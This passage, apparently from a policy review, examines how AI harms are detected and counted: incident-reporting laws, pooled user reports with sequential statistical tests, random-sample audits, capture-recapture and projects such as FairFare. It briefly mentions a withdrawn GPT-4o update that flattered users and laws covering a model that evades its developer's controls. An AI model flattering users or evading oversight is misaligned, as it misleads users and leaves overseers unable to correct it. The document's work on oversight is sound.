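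Mengesha and colleagues describe both laws as limited to catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. California sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The death of one teenager after months of conversations with a chatbot would almost certainly fall below that threshold.

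| Law | Who reports | What counts | Can the public complain? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Articles 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Yes, through Article 85 | No required publication of reports |
| EU, Article 85 | Any person or organisation | A suspected breach of the Act | Yes | No required publication of complaints |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Yes, but only about those incidents | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
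| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Severe safety incidents | Not about ordinary harm | No required publication of individual reports |

California's SB 53 deserves some credit for requiring the state's emergency office to accept reports from the public as well as from developers. But people outside a company are unlikely to notice when someone steals a model or when a model evades its developer's controls. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers, and they are far more likely to know about such incidents.

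### How much a duty to report can add

A reporting law acts mainly on disclosure, one of the six filters. A provider still has to find out that something went wrong and connect it with its AI system. If Michigan's benefits agency had bought MiDAS under a law like Article 73, the supplier might have seen nothing to report in 2014, because the false accusations looked like successful fraud findings. Article 72 could help if regulators require providers to monitor outcomes such as appeals and don't accept an uptime chart instead.

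Confidential reports also add little to the public databases. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, which suggests that publication itself can change behaviour. The argument for confidentiality comes from aviation, where people report their mistakes partly because NASA keeps their names secret.

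Mandatory and voluntary reporting can work side by side. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) recommend mandatory disclosure for severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymised database at NIST for the rest, modelled on NASA's. They also want insurers to pool data from their policyholders. In medicine, an American project that pooled malpractice claims led to safer practices and helped to reduce deaths. Insurance claims would add harms that never made the news, but only where someone had the evidence and money to pursue a claim.

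From December 2027, the same European authority may receive both a provider's incident reports under Article 73 of the EU AI Act and the public's complaints under Article 85, which would let it compare the two. If 40 people complain about a hiring system and its provider has reported nothing, the complaints may be mistaken or too minor to count as serious incidents. The authority could check by asking for the monitoring data that Article 72 requires the provider to keep.

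## Pooling individual reports to find systemic harm

An official who settles complaints about a hiring system one by one may never learn whether forty complaints describe forty unrelated problems or the same problem. Aggregated individual reporting means collecting many people's reports about one AI system and analysing them together to find patterns. Jessica Dai, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is the lead author of three papers on it. One defines the idea, one works out the statistics, and one applies it to an AI tool in a hospital.

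### Reports, analysis and action

The defining paper, which Dai and colleagues first published in 2025 and revised in June 2026, requires three things:

1. People affected by a particular system report specific experiences with it.
2. An administrator combines the reports over time to work out how the system behaves.
3. If the combined reports show certain results, the administrator acts.

The researchers knew of no public scheme for AI in mainstream use that met all three requirements. The AI incident databases cover every system at once, so their entries contain little information about how any single system behaves. Anthropic's Clio covers one system, but it analyses conversations in general rather than those that somebody thought had gone wrong. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists four choices in designing a reporting system: which events count, what information to collect,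 who must or may report, and who receives the results. To meet the third requirement, designers must also decide what result would make someone act.

Pooling is especially useful for AI because everybody expects AI systems to make some mistakes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter. A report that it let through one junk email is of little use to the developer, while a report of an easy trick that gets any email past the filter is valuable on its own. But no single email could prove that the filter blocks more legitimate mail from Nigerian businesses than from Canadian ones.

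Flaw disclosure works well for simple tricks that make an AI system misbehave. The practice comes from computer security, where a researcher privately tells a company about a weakness and allows time for a fix before publishing. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems let people report anonymously. The survey found little evidence that developers passed reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. The paper also introduces a tool of the same name, which has six required fields and can send one report to several developers, security agencies and databases.

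Longpre and others had proposed a broader scheme for flaw disclosure in 2025. Dai and colleagues think a pooled system should borrow much of it, but they consider disclosure insufficient alone because companies usually resolve flaws one report at a time. FLARE-AI doesn't change that because it does not store reports centrally. Recipients would have to do any counting, although a common format would make this easier. Flaw disclosure also suits people who know they have found a flaw. Someone denied a loan usually can't tell whether the bank's algorithm treated them unfairly until they know what happened to other applicants.

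### Vaccine reports and bank complaints

Two US federal health agencies jointly run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which they use to look for patterns across reports rather than to settle individual cases. It takes voluntary reports from patients and mandatory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. One report can't show that a vaccine caused an illness, because vaccinated people also fall ill by coincidence, so officials look for an illness that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. In July 2021, for example, the reporting rate for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, was higher after Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine than after the mRNA vaccines, and the FDA added a warning that month.

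The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau collects complaints about banks and lenders and passes each one to the company, which has to respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that came from patterns in these complaints. There may be some, since agencies don't always reveal what started an investigation. But academic researchers have found troubling trends in the same complaints, so the data would support a search for patterns. An AI regulator could both make companies answer each person and count complaints across people.

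VAERS captures some severe harms fairly well. It received reports of an estimated 47% of cases of a bowel disorder after rotavirus vaccination and 68% of polio cases caused by the oral polio vaccine. Both figures are far above the 14% that hospital staff reported in the first federal study, but doctors already knew to look for these conditions.

A pattern in VAERS still needs to be checked against other evidence, such as medical records. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome*, a study of 21 years of reports, warns that these reports can't establish how common an illness is or whether a vaccine caused it. A separate programme, described in slides from HCSRN (2023), a network of health researchers, monitored 23 serious outcomes after COVID-19 vaccination. Whenever a vaccinated person developed one of them, the researchers compared people vaccinated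 1–21 days earlier with similar people vaccinated 22–42 days earlier. An illness that the vaccine caused within three weeks should be more common in the first group, whether or not anyone reports it.

### Who should collect the reports

Dai and colleagues describe three possible administrators:

| Administrator | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | OpenAI, for ChatGPT | Knows what changed and can withdraw a version | Can narrow the scope or ignore the results |
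| A customer | A hospital, for an AI note-taker | Can change how staff use the product and press the supplier | Can't repair the product itself |
| An outside body | A nonprofit, for a bank's lending algorithm | Can use publicity or the courts | Knows little beyond the reports and may run out of money |

A developer can act fastest, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days. Likes and reposts on X had served as informal pooling, because they showed how many people had noticed the same problem.

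The outside body has the strongest reason to publish bad news but the least information. A law could help by making developers give that body user numbers and a list of updates, without handing over private conversations.

### From a share of reports to a relative risk

Suppose one group makes up 20% of a system's users but files 35% of the reports. The system may harm these people more often, or they may be more willing to report. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows what an administrator can conclude by assuming a limit on how much groups differ in their willingness to report.

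The calculation uses the report-to-incidence ratio, which is the number of reports divided by the number of harms. Unlike a capture rate, it includes mistaken reports. Suppose a system harms 100 people. If 30 of them file reports, and so do 90 people it did not harm, the capture rate is 30% but the report-to-incidence ratio is 1.2.

For any group:

reports per person = harms per person × report-to-incidence ratio

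Relative risk is a group's rate of harm divided by the average rate for the whole population. Dividing the equation for the group by the same equation for the whole population gives:

share of reports ÷ share of population = relative risk × (group's report-to-incidence ratio ÷ average ratio)

The left side is the group's reports per person compared with the average. Suppose it is at least β, and the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the average. Then:

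relative risk ≥ β ÷ b

In the example, the group has 2,000 of the 10,000 users and 350 of the 1,000 reports. That is 17.5 reports per 100 people, compared with an average of 10, so β is 1.75. If the group files at most 25% more reports per harm than average, b is 1.25 and the relative risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4, meaning the group suffers harm at least 40% more often than average. The gap with everyone else is wider, because the average includes the group itself. If the group's rate is 1.4 times the average, the other users' rate is 0.9 times the average, and the group's risk is about 1.56 times theirs.

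An administrator can't determine b from the reports, but can calculate how large it would have to be to explain the pattern without any extra harm. Here b would have to be 1.75, meaning that this group files 75% more reports per harm than average. That may be plausible for programmers reporting software bugs, but it is much less plausible for men and women reporting the same side effect.

The groups don't have to be demographic. Dai and colleagues suggest comparing batches of a medicine, and complaints can be sorted by server in the same way. In the earlier example of misrouted replies, the faulty server's share of complaints was about 17 times its share of replies. Users couldn't see which server had answered them, so they had little reason to treat one server's mistakes differently from another's.

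If a fault harms every group equally, comparing groups won't reveal it. A chatbot that flatters all its users would leave each group's share of reports unchanged. To find the problem, the company would have to compare model versions or time periods.

### Testing while reports arrive

The first few reports can easily mislead. A group with 20% of users has about a 12% chance of filing at least four of the first ten reports even if nothing is wrong. Statisticians usually deal with this by choosing a sample size in advance and testing once, with a false-alarm risk of perhaps 5%.

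An administrator who wants an early warning will check repeatedly, and every check is another chance for a false alarm. Five evenly spaced checks with the usual 5% threshold raise the overall risk to about 14%, and ten raise it to about 19%. With enough checks, a false alarm becomes almost certain. A sequential test limits the overall risk of a false alarm, no matter how often the administrator checks.

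One of the tests that Dai and colleagues use works like a series of bets. Suppose the administrator wants to know whether a group with 20% of users files more than 25% of reports, which is 1.25 times its share of users. The administrator starts with an imaginary $1 and bets an eighth of the current money that the next report will come from the group. The odds are three to one, which is fair if the group files exactly 25% of reports. A win multiplies the money by 1.375, and a loss by 0.875.

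If the group's true share is 25%, the money neither grows nor shrinks on average:

(0.25 × 1.375) + (0.75 × 0.875) = 1

If the true share is lower, the money shrinks on average. In either case, a theorem called Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of ever reaching $10 is at most one in ten. The administrator can therefore check after every report and raise an alarm at $10, with at most a 10% risk of a false one.

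If 35 of the first 100 reports come from the group, the money grows to:

1.375³⁵ × 0.875⁶⁵ ≈ $11.80

That is enough for an alarm. With 25 reports from the group, the administrator would have only about 13 cents left. The real test also changes the size of the bet after each report to adapt to the evidence.

To test many groups at once, the researchers run a separate series of bets for each group and raise the target in proportion to the number of groups. With 29 groups, the target rises from $10 to $290. Reaching it takes fewer extra reports than it might seem, because the winnings compound. In this example, a group with 35% of reports would typically reach $10 after about 93 reports and $290 after about 230.

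### Heart inflammation and mortgage denials

Dai and colleagues ran their tests on past VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm. They set β at 2, which allows for a group filing mistaken reports at up to twice the population's overall reporting rate.

The betting test would have flagged men aged 18–29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12–17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. With β at 3, it would have needed 80 and 302 reports, respectively. According to *Clinical Presentation and Outcomes of Myocarditis Post mRNA Vaccination*, VAERS had 1,522 reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination by 2 September.

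These dates look very early. According to the same review, the first reports of myocarditis after mRNA vaccination came from Israel in April 2021. *An Overview of Vaccines against SARS-CoV-2 in the COVID-19 Pandemic Era* says the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention included the condition in its benefit-risk assessment on 23 June, more than six weeks after the second alarm would have occurred.

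But the researchers knew to look for myocarditis. They suggest that a real administrator could have learned where to look from doctors' case reports, though on the review's timeline those came after the March alarm. Without that clue, the administrator would have had to test many conditions at once. In the betting example, testing 100 conditions in each of the 29 groups raises the target from $290 to $29,000, and the number of reports of a condition typically needed to reach it from about 230 to about 420. An early warning would still have been possible, but probably not by 23 March.

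The second trial used real decisions on 2019 mortgage applications to three of the largest American lenders. The researchers counted it as harm when a lender turned down someone with a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and they compared 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. No reporting system existed, so they simulated three patterns of reporting, in which only people whose applications failed could file a report.

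This table gives average results for the betting test over 100 random orderings of the reports. The relative risk is the true figure for the first group the test flagged.

| Who reports | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | Relative risk | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people in better financial health | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone turned down | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
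| Mostly people in worse financial health | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

A stricter threshold needed far more reports. In one of the 100 runs behind the figure of 16,425, the test had still not raised an alarm after 40,000 reports. A small nonprofit might wait years to receive that many. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low threshold and raising it later, which their method allows without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

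They also tried two versions of a simpler test, which counts each group's reports and compares the count with a rising limit. The version with a strict guarantee was much slower than the betting test, needing between 1,065 and 2,002 reports with β at 1.2. The approximate version needed only 60 to 85. But in one of the harder simulations, it first flagged groups whose average relative risk was just 1.05, which is hardly a disparity. The betting test is a reasonable compromise between the two.

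The simulations also tested what happens when the assumption about b is wrong. The highest threshold allowed for a group with 1.5 times the average report-to-incidence ratio, but in one simulation a group's ratio reached 2.7 times the average. The bound no longer guaranteed anything for such a group, though the betting test still found groups with a substantially higher risk on average.

However, the measure of harm counts denials of financially healthy people as a share of all the group's applicants. A group with a larger share of healthy applicants could therefore have a higher rate even if lenders treated them no worse than healthy applicants from other groups. Lenders may also have refused people for other reasons, such as a poor credit history. An alarm would be a good reason to examine the loan files, but it wouldn't prove discrimination.

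### What doctors reported about an AI scribe

An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied feedback on a scribe made by the company Abridge, which doctors at a large US hospital system could choose to use. The data covered 50,123 appointments with 470 doctors between June 2024 and October 2025. Doctors could type a comment about each note in the app.

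Doctors left 467 comments, on fewer than 1% of appointments. Only 55 doctors wrote any, and one of them wrote 151, almost a third of the total.

The researchers used software to group comments with similar meanings, much as Clio groups conversations. They removed groups that had nothing to do with safety, such as one-word praise, and grouped the remaining 390 comments again. They needed the second pass because the first had left 148 comments ungrouped, some of which clearly described safety problems.

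Medication errors were the largest category, with 72 comments (18.5% of those that remained). Doctors reported wrong drug names, wrong doses and unclear instructions for changing a dose gradually. Other comments described invented diagnoses, statements attributed to the wrong person, and details omitted from discussions of surgical risks. These comments are specific enough for the hospital to warn its doctors and for the supplier to start fixing the problems.

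The 18.5% is a share of comments, not an error rate. It also depends on a loose definition of safety, since the 390 comments included complaints about formatting and missing phone numbers. Dai and colleagues point out that a doctor may correct a mistake without reporting it, so the 415 doctors who wrote nothing may have seen many errors.

The second-largest category, with 67 comments, concerned sleep medicine and seems to have come mainly from one specialist who commented often. The scribe may be bad at sleep medicine, or this doctor may have been more diligent than the others. The researchers tried capping each doctor at ten comments, but the sleep category remained. A better check would be to ask other sleep specialists, or to compare some of their notes with what they and their patients said.

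A separate survey reached more doctors, drawing 428 responses from 279 users of several scribes, including 50 who used Abridge. Some said the notes were accurate and needed little editing, while others described invented examination findings and incorrect vaccination records. Asking everyone reached people who would never have commented in the app, and it collected good experiences as well as bad. But neither source included patients, who might have noticed that a note described a symptom they never had.

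### Unequal willingness to report

The bound β ÷ b protects against over-reporting by a group, but not against under-reporting. Suppose a system harms a group twice as often as average, and the group files half as many reports per harm as average. Its share of reports will equal its share of users, so the test will miss the disparity. People who speak little English, or who fear the agency they would be complaining about, could easily under-report in this way.

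*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds little research on helping people with limited technical knowledge to report. A form that asks them to name the type of flaw will exclude many of them, so the administrator should choose the category later.

Different groups also report different problems. *Change Point Analysis for Detecting Vaccine Safety Signals* found that, in a Korean database of vaccine reports, consumers were more likely than health professionals to report fainting or dizziness after HPV vaccination. A system that collected reports only from professionals would have given these complaints less weight.

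Incentives and publicity can change reporting from one month to the next. *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) describes a US government plan to reimburse doctors who report suspected vaccine side effects. Payment could bring in cases that busy doctors would otherwise not report, but it would also make later totals hard to compare with earlier ones. In CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, the physician Jake Scott argues that the new system will make the evidence worse.

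An administrator could reduce this problem by keeping paid and unpaid reports separate. For AI products, the administrator could invite a random group of users to report while others see only the usual button. The difference in reporting rates would show how much the invitation affects reporting, but not how many harms go unreported in both groups.

### Organised campaigns

Some people may file reports to trigger an alarm. Dai and colleagues compare this risk to review bombing, in which many people post hostile reviews together. Suppose a system has received 1,000 honest reports, 200 of them from a group that makes up 20% of users. Another 231 false reports in that group's name would raise its share to 35%, the level that looked alarming in the earlier example. For a group that makes up 1% of users, eight false reports would be enough to raise its share to 1.75 times the expected level, though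 the betting test would normally need more evidence to raise an alarm.

A campaign could also hide harm. If a group has genuinely filed 350 of 1,000 reports, 750 extra reports from other people would reduce its share from 35% to 20%. The betting test doesn't protect against this because its guarantee covers chance, not deliberate manipulation.

Requiring an account or a conversation transcript would make false reports harder to produce, but it would also deter people with private or embarrassing problems and exclude affected people who never used the system. It might be better to accept every report but analyse verified ones separately. If a pattern appears only among unverified reports that arrived on the same afternoon, the administrator should investigate before announcing anything.

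Sincere reports can also surge for reasons that have little to do with the product. *Change Point Analysis for Detecting Vaccine Safety Signals* discusses reports of two chronic conditions after HPV vaccination. Regulators investigated and found little connection with the vaccine, but the people who reported the conditions could still have been seriously ill. An administrator may insult real patients by dismissing a surge as a campaign, or frighten other people away from a useful product by accepting it without checking.

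### Populations nobody has counted

The calculation also requires the group's share of the population. For vaccines, Dai and colleagues had national figures by age and by sex but not for the two combined, so they estimated the share of young men by multiplying the share of young people by the share of men, which assumes the same proportion of men at every age. For mortgages, they had unusually good data because US lenders must disclose the applications they receive.

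A chatbot company may not know its users' ages, and an outside body may not know how many users there are. A modest error in a group's estimated share of users can erase the result. If the group with 35% of reports makes up 28% of users instead of the estimated 20%, β falls from 1.75 to 1.25. With b at 1.25, the lower bound on relative risk is then 1, so the reports give no evidence of extra harm.

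As with the insurers' denial rates, the number of people may be the wrong measure of exposure. If the group makes up 20% of users but has 35% of the conversations, its members may report more only because they use the chatbot more. The administrator should repeat the calculation with conversations instead of users as the population.

An administrator can compare the contents of the reports even without population figures. Vaccine researchers use disproportionality analysis to check whether an illness makes up a larger share of the reports about one vaccine than of the reports about others. The same method could show that 12% of reports about a new chatbot version mention delusions, compared with 3% for older versions. But, as with Claude's user ratings, the share could rise only because the new version has fewer ordinary faults.

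When a system affects people who never use it, there may be no sensible population to count. For example, nobody knows how many people have received a message that a chatbot wrote. Reports from these people can still identify a problem, but they can't be used to calculate a relative risk.

### Administrators who ignore the results

In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. According to Dai and colleagues, the study's main findings were that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for these videos and that the problem was worst for people who did not speak English. YouTube responded in public but never said whether it had changed the algorithm because of the study.

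FairFare, which pools data on ride-hailing drivers' pay, had a clearer effect. Its figures helped drivers to organise and led directly to legislation. Drivers already suspected that the companies were underpaying them, and the pooled data stopped the companies from dismissing each case as an exception. Outside projects like this depend on continued funding, and UberCheats, a browser extension that monitored Uber, no longer exists.

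Before the first report arrives, an administrator can publish what result will count as an alarm and what action will follow, which makes the results harder to ignore. A hospital could promise to suspend an AI scribe's medication summaries if a sequential test flags one of its clinics, and to check a sample of notes before turning the summaries back on. A developer could promise to give the reports to an outside reviewer within a week of an alarm. Either might still break its promise, but the people who filed reports would know.

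## Checking the dashboard against an independent sample

Even a well-run scheme for pooling reports misses everyone who never files a report. To find these people, an organisation has to pick cases at random, before it knows whether anything went wrong. It then establishes what happened in each case before checking whether the dashboard recorded any harm. US federal inspectors did this with hospital records, and most organisations that make decisions about named people could do it too.

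### Drawing the sample

Take an invented benefits agency whose software cut 50,000 people's payments last year. The agency's dashboard lists 750 cases in which a wrong cut left someone unable to pay for essentials. All 750 came from complaints and appeals, and staff have confirmed them. To find out how many it missed, the agency could proceed like this:

1. Staff write down what counts as harm, then draw 400 of the 50,000 cuts at random from the payment records. Drawing from the complaints file would leave out the people they are looking for.
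2. Two reviewers read each case file, and an interviewer phones the person. None of them knows whether the case is on the dashboard, because a reviewer who has heard about a complaint may look harder for a mistake.
3. A colleague matches the results to the dashboard, using case numbers. A misspelt name can make a recorded harm look like a missing one.
4. Staff investigate every mismatch.

The files and the interviews reveal different problems. A claimant may not know that the software used the wrong income figure, and her file won't show that she borrowed money to pay the rent.

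Suppose 24 of the 400 cases involved harm and the dashboard had six of them:

capture rate = 6 ÷ 24 = 25%

The other 18 cases are more useful to the agency than the percentage. Perhaps ten of these people never contacted anyone. Five phoned, but the call centre logged their calls as general enquiries. Three appealed after the deadline, and nobody counted late appeals. The agency could easily start counting calls and late appeals like these eight. Counting them in this sample would have raised the capture rate to 14 out of 24, or 58%, but no change to the call codes would have found the ten people who never made contact.

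Mismatches in the other direction also need checking. If the dashboard lists a harm that the reviewers did not find, the entry may be a mistake, or the reviewers may have missed something. The agency also has to correct the payments it now knows are wrong, including any wrongful cuts it has interviewed people about.

### How much 24 cases can show

With only 24 harmful cases, the result could be far from the true value by chance. The 95% interval is about 10% to 47%. The method used to calculate this range includes the true value at least 95% of the time.

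The agency can conclude that its dashboard probably misses more than half the harm, since even the top of the range is below 50%. It can't tell whether the dashboard misses 55% or 90%. If next year's sample gave a capture rate of 35%, the agency would have no good reason to announce an improvement.

The estimate of total harm is less uncertain because it uses all 400 cases. A harm rate of 6% implies about 3,000 harms among the 50,000 cuts, with a 95% interval of roughly 1,900 to 4,400. Dividing the 750 confirmed cases by the ends of that interval gives a capture rate between 17% and 39%. This range is narrower than 10% to 47% because it uses the dashboard's full count rather than only the six entries in the sample, but it depends on the count of 750 being correct.

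A more precise estimate would take much more work. To measure a capture rate of 25% to within five percentage points, the agency would need about 290 harmful cases and would have to review about 4,800 cuts to find them. If each cut takes two hours of review and half an hour of interviewing, the first sample takes 1,000 hours and the larger one 12,000. The first sample is enough to justify fixing the call codes, but not to compare two offices or set a target.

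Random sampling also works badly for rare harms. In the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, 0.018% showed signs that a user had acted against their own values. A company would have to review about 130,000 randomly chosen conversations to find 24 like that.

Reviewers could save work by sampling more heavily where they expect trouble, for example by reading one in ten conversations about a personal crisis and one in 10,000 about programming. Each harmful conversation they find then counts as ten in the first group and 10,000 in the second. The estimate is still unbiased, but a single harmful conversation in the programming sample would greatly change the total.

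### Estimating the total from two lists

An organisation that can't draw a random sample but has two incomplete lists of harm can use capture-recapture to estimate the total. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check how many in a second catch are marked.

Suppose complaints have revealed 200 harms and an audit has revealed 150, with 30 on both lists. Complaints therefore captured 30 of the audit's 150 harms, or 20%. If they captured the same share of all harms, the 200 complaints are 20% of the total:

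total ≈ 200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000

The two lists contain 320 different harms (200 + 150 − 30), so about 680 of the estimated 1,000 are on neither. A standard calculation of the uncertainty due to chance gives a range of roughly 750 to 1,300 for the total.

The method assumes that a harm on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. That is often false, because the harms people complain about tend to be the ones an auditor would notice. In this invented case the true total is 2,000:

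| Type of harm | True number | In complaints | In audit | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 400 | 120 | 90 | 27 |
| Subtle | 1,600 | 80 | 60 | 3 |
| All | 2,000 | 200 | 150 | 30 |

The bottom row has the same 200, 150 and 30 as before, so the formula still gives a total of 1,000, which implies that 680 harms are on neither list. The real number on neither list is 1,680.

An analyst who could tell obvious harms from subtle ones could estimate them separately, getting 120 × 90 ÷ 27 = 400 obvious harms and 80 × 60 ÷ 3 = 1,600 subtle ones, both correct. But the second estimate depends on only three shared cases, and a fourth would reduce it to 1,200. Separate estimates also miss people who have no chance of being on either list. The brother who received a chatbot's message believed his sister had written it, so he wouldn't complain about the chatbot or appear in an audit of its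 users.

The estimate can also be too high. If an agency closes a file when it settles a complaint, and the auditors look only at open files, the overlap will be too small. Poor matching also raises the estimate, to 1,500 if staff overlook ten of the 30 shared cases.

A random sample avoids most of this, because every case has the same chance of selection whether or not anyone complained. For the benefits agency, the dashboard is one list and the 24 harms in the sample are the other. The formula gives 750 × 24 ÷ 6 = 3,000, the same as 6% of 50,000. Auditors who choose cases by instinct may find more harm per hour, but their list is much less useful for estimating how many harms both lists missed.

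### Asking volunteers for data

Outsiders usually can't draw a random sample, because the company holds the list of users. They can ask for volunteers instead, as Mozilla did with RegretsReporter, a browser extension that let people report YouTube videos they regretted watching. According to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets*, 37,380 people in 190 countries installed the extension. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 1,662 of them sent 3,362 reports.

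Only about 4% of the volunteers therefore reported anything. The rest may have watched nothing they regretted, or they may have forgotten about the extension. People who install a tool for catching YouTube's mistakes probably aren't typical viewers. Daily Dot reported that 71% of the reports concerned videos YouTube had recommended, but that number means little on its own, since recommendations may also account for much of what people watch.

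The study's evidence was stronger for findings that didn't need a rate. Mozilla's researchers, with assistants from the University of Exeter, compared the reported videos with YouTube's own rules. Among the videos they thought YouTube should remove or stop recommending, misinformation was the most common category, especially about COVID-19. YouTube had already stated its rules, whereas viewers can reasonably disagree about which videos are regrettable. Some well-checked examples are enough to show that YouTube's algorithm recommended videos that broke those rules, and it doesn't matter much who sent the examples in.

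FairFare pools ride-hailing drivers' pay data to estimate Uber's "take rate", the percentage of a passenger's fare that the company keeps. In *FairFare*, Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the tool with a Colorado drivers' union, which Princeton University's *New tool drives gig workers toward wage transparency* names as Colorado Independent Drivers United. Some organisers blamed the failure of a 2023 pay transparency bill on the company lobbyists' ability to cite internal data, while the union had anecdotes and screenshots.

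The researchers first suggested that passengers scan a code in the car and enter what they had paid. Drivers objected that a passenger might complain and get them removed from the app. In the final design, drivers consented and linked their Uber accounts through Argyle, a service that retrieves work records. This required no contact with passengers and included rides from years before FairFare existed. To check the records, two of the researchers took rides together, one as the driver and the other as the passenger, and found that the recorded prices and pay matched what each saw in the app.

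The union recruited 45 drivers by email, in WhatsApp groups and at the airport. Their 76,625 rides between January 2017 and November 2024 had an average take rate of 30%. The average rose to about 44% around 2021–2022 and then fell to about 24% in 2024.

Other researchers found the opposite trend. NELP (2025), an American workers' rights group, cites a Columbia Business School study in which Uber's take rate rose from about 32% when the company introduced a new pricing system to 42% by the end of 2024. It also cites an Oxford study that suggests the rate rose to around 30% in the United Kingdom. The studies cover different places and may define the rate differently, so FairFare's figures could be right for its drivers.

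But FairFare's 76,625 rides came from only 45 drivers, and the union didn't choose them at random. One driver's rides have a lot in common, such as the city and working hours, so an extra thousand from that driver add little information about anyone else. For a claim about Colorado's drivers, the sample size is closer to 45. The researchers also removed rides on which Uber lost money, for instance because the passenger had a discount, which raises the average take rate.

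### What people remember

The FairFare researchers also surveyed the drivers, asking them to guess their take rate before showing them the real one. The drivers guessed 55% on average, but the rate in the records was 33%. They thought 21% would be fair.

The drivers were right that Uber took more than they considered fair, but they overestimated the gap by a factor of nearly three. Without the records, a survey would have reported that Uber kept more than half of each fare. The error is understandable because drivers normally saw only their own pay and heard about the fare when a passenger was angry about it. People affected by other AI systems may also remember the worst cases best, so an interviewer should ask about a particular recent event and compare the answer with any document that records it.

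Records can't replace the survey, though. Uber's data don't include what drivers think is fair, and a benefits file doesn't show that someone went a week without enough food.

### What FairFare changed

Colorado passed a transparency bill in 2024 that took effect on 1 February 2025. According to *Revolutionizing Rideshare*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), it requires companies like Uber and Lyft to tell drivers and passengers what the driver earns and how much the company keeps.

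How much of this was due to FairFare is uncertain. In the 2025 version of the paper, organisers credited it with helping influence the bill's wording and passage. The abstract of the journal version, *FairFare* (2026), refers more cautiously to helping "influence state-level advocacy". Both claims are weaker than the direct effect on legislation that Dai and colleagues describe. Calacci and colleagues point out that the organisers hoped to keep working with them and were "largely uncritical" in interviews.

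Colorado also hasn't limited the take rate, despite knowing it. In May 2026, a state Senate committee voted six to three to reject a bill on take rates (TSS Colorado, *Legislators again look to boost rideshare safety*, 2026).

### People who don't answer

Drawing names at random doesn't help much if half the people ignore the invitation. Suppose a chatbot company invites 800 randomly chosen users to an interview, 400 accept, and 24 of those 400, or 6%, describe harm. If none of the 400 who didn't accept were harmed, the true rate among all 800 is 3%, and if all of them were, it is 53%.

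The company could narrow that range by choosing 80 of the 400 people who didn't answer, again at random, and trying much harder to reach them, with repeated calls, evening appointments or payment for their time. Inviting another 800 people wouldn't narrow it. If the company reached all 80 and eight had suffered harm, that would suggest about 40 among the 400. The overall rate would then be (24 + 40) ÷ 800, or 8%. In practice some of the 80 would still refuse, but the remaining uncertainty would be far smaller.

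Non-response can also recreate the problem with overlapping lists. If the people who agree to an interview are the ones who like to complain, the dashboard will seem to capture more harm than it does. The people worst affected may also be the hardest to reach. A claimant who lost her home has probably changed address, and a user in an acute crisis is unlikely to book a video call. Cases where the user has died need other sources, such as relatives or coroners' records.

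Sampling people who never used the system poses a different problem, because a company has no list of them. A survey of the general public could include them, but it would be expensive. If one adult in 500 had been harmed by a message that a chatbot wrote for someone else, 5,000 interviews would reach about ten such people, and most of them might not know that a chatbot was involved. Public posts are a cheaper source. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT in which posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. But measuring how common such use was would require usage data that only OpenAI has.

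### Protecting the people in the sample

Interviews and case reviews expose private information about people who, unlike complainants, never asked anyone to look at their case. Benefit claimants may also worry that an honest answer will cost them money. An agency can reduce both problems by hiring an independent interviewer who reports results anonymously and passes on a claimant's name only if the claimant wants the agency to correct a mistake.

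FairFare's safeguards were similar. Calacci and colleagues stored names and contact details apart from the ride data, kept the combined data within the research team, and deleted a driver's data on request. The times and places of rides could still identify a driver, and Uber could in theory have used a court order to find out who took part. Drivers also had to trust Argyle not to resell their data.

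A legal right to their own data can help people contribute it without the company's goodwill, but only if the company complies. In the European Union, individuals can request the data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a London group, tried to use such requests to pool drivers' data, but Calacci and colleagues report that the platforms' failure to comply hampered the effort.

### What the new outside evaluators can see

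AI companies could avoid some of these obstacles by letting an outsider draw the sample. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators much more access. The access they have described covers models, documents and employees but does not appear to include contact with affected people.

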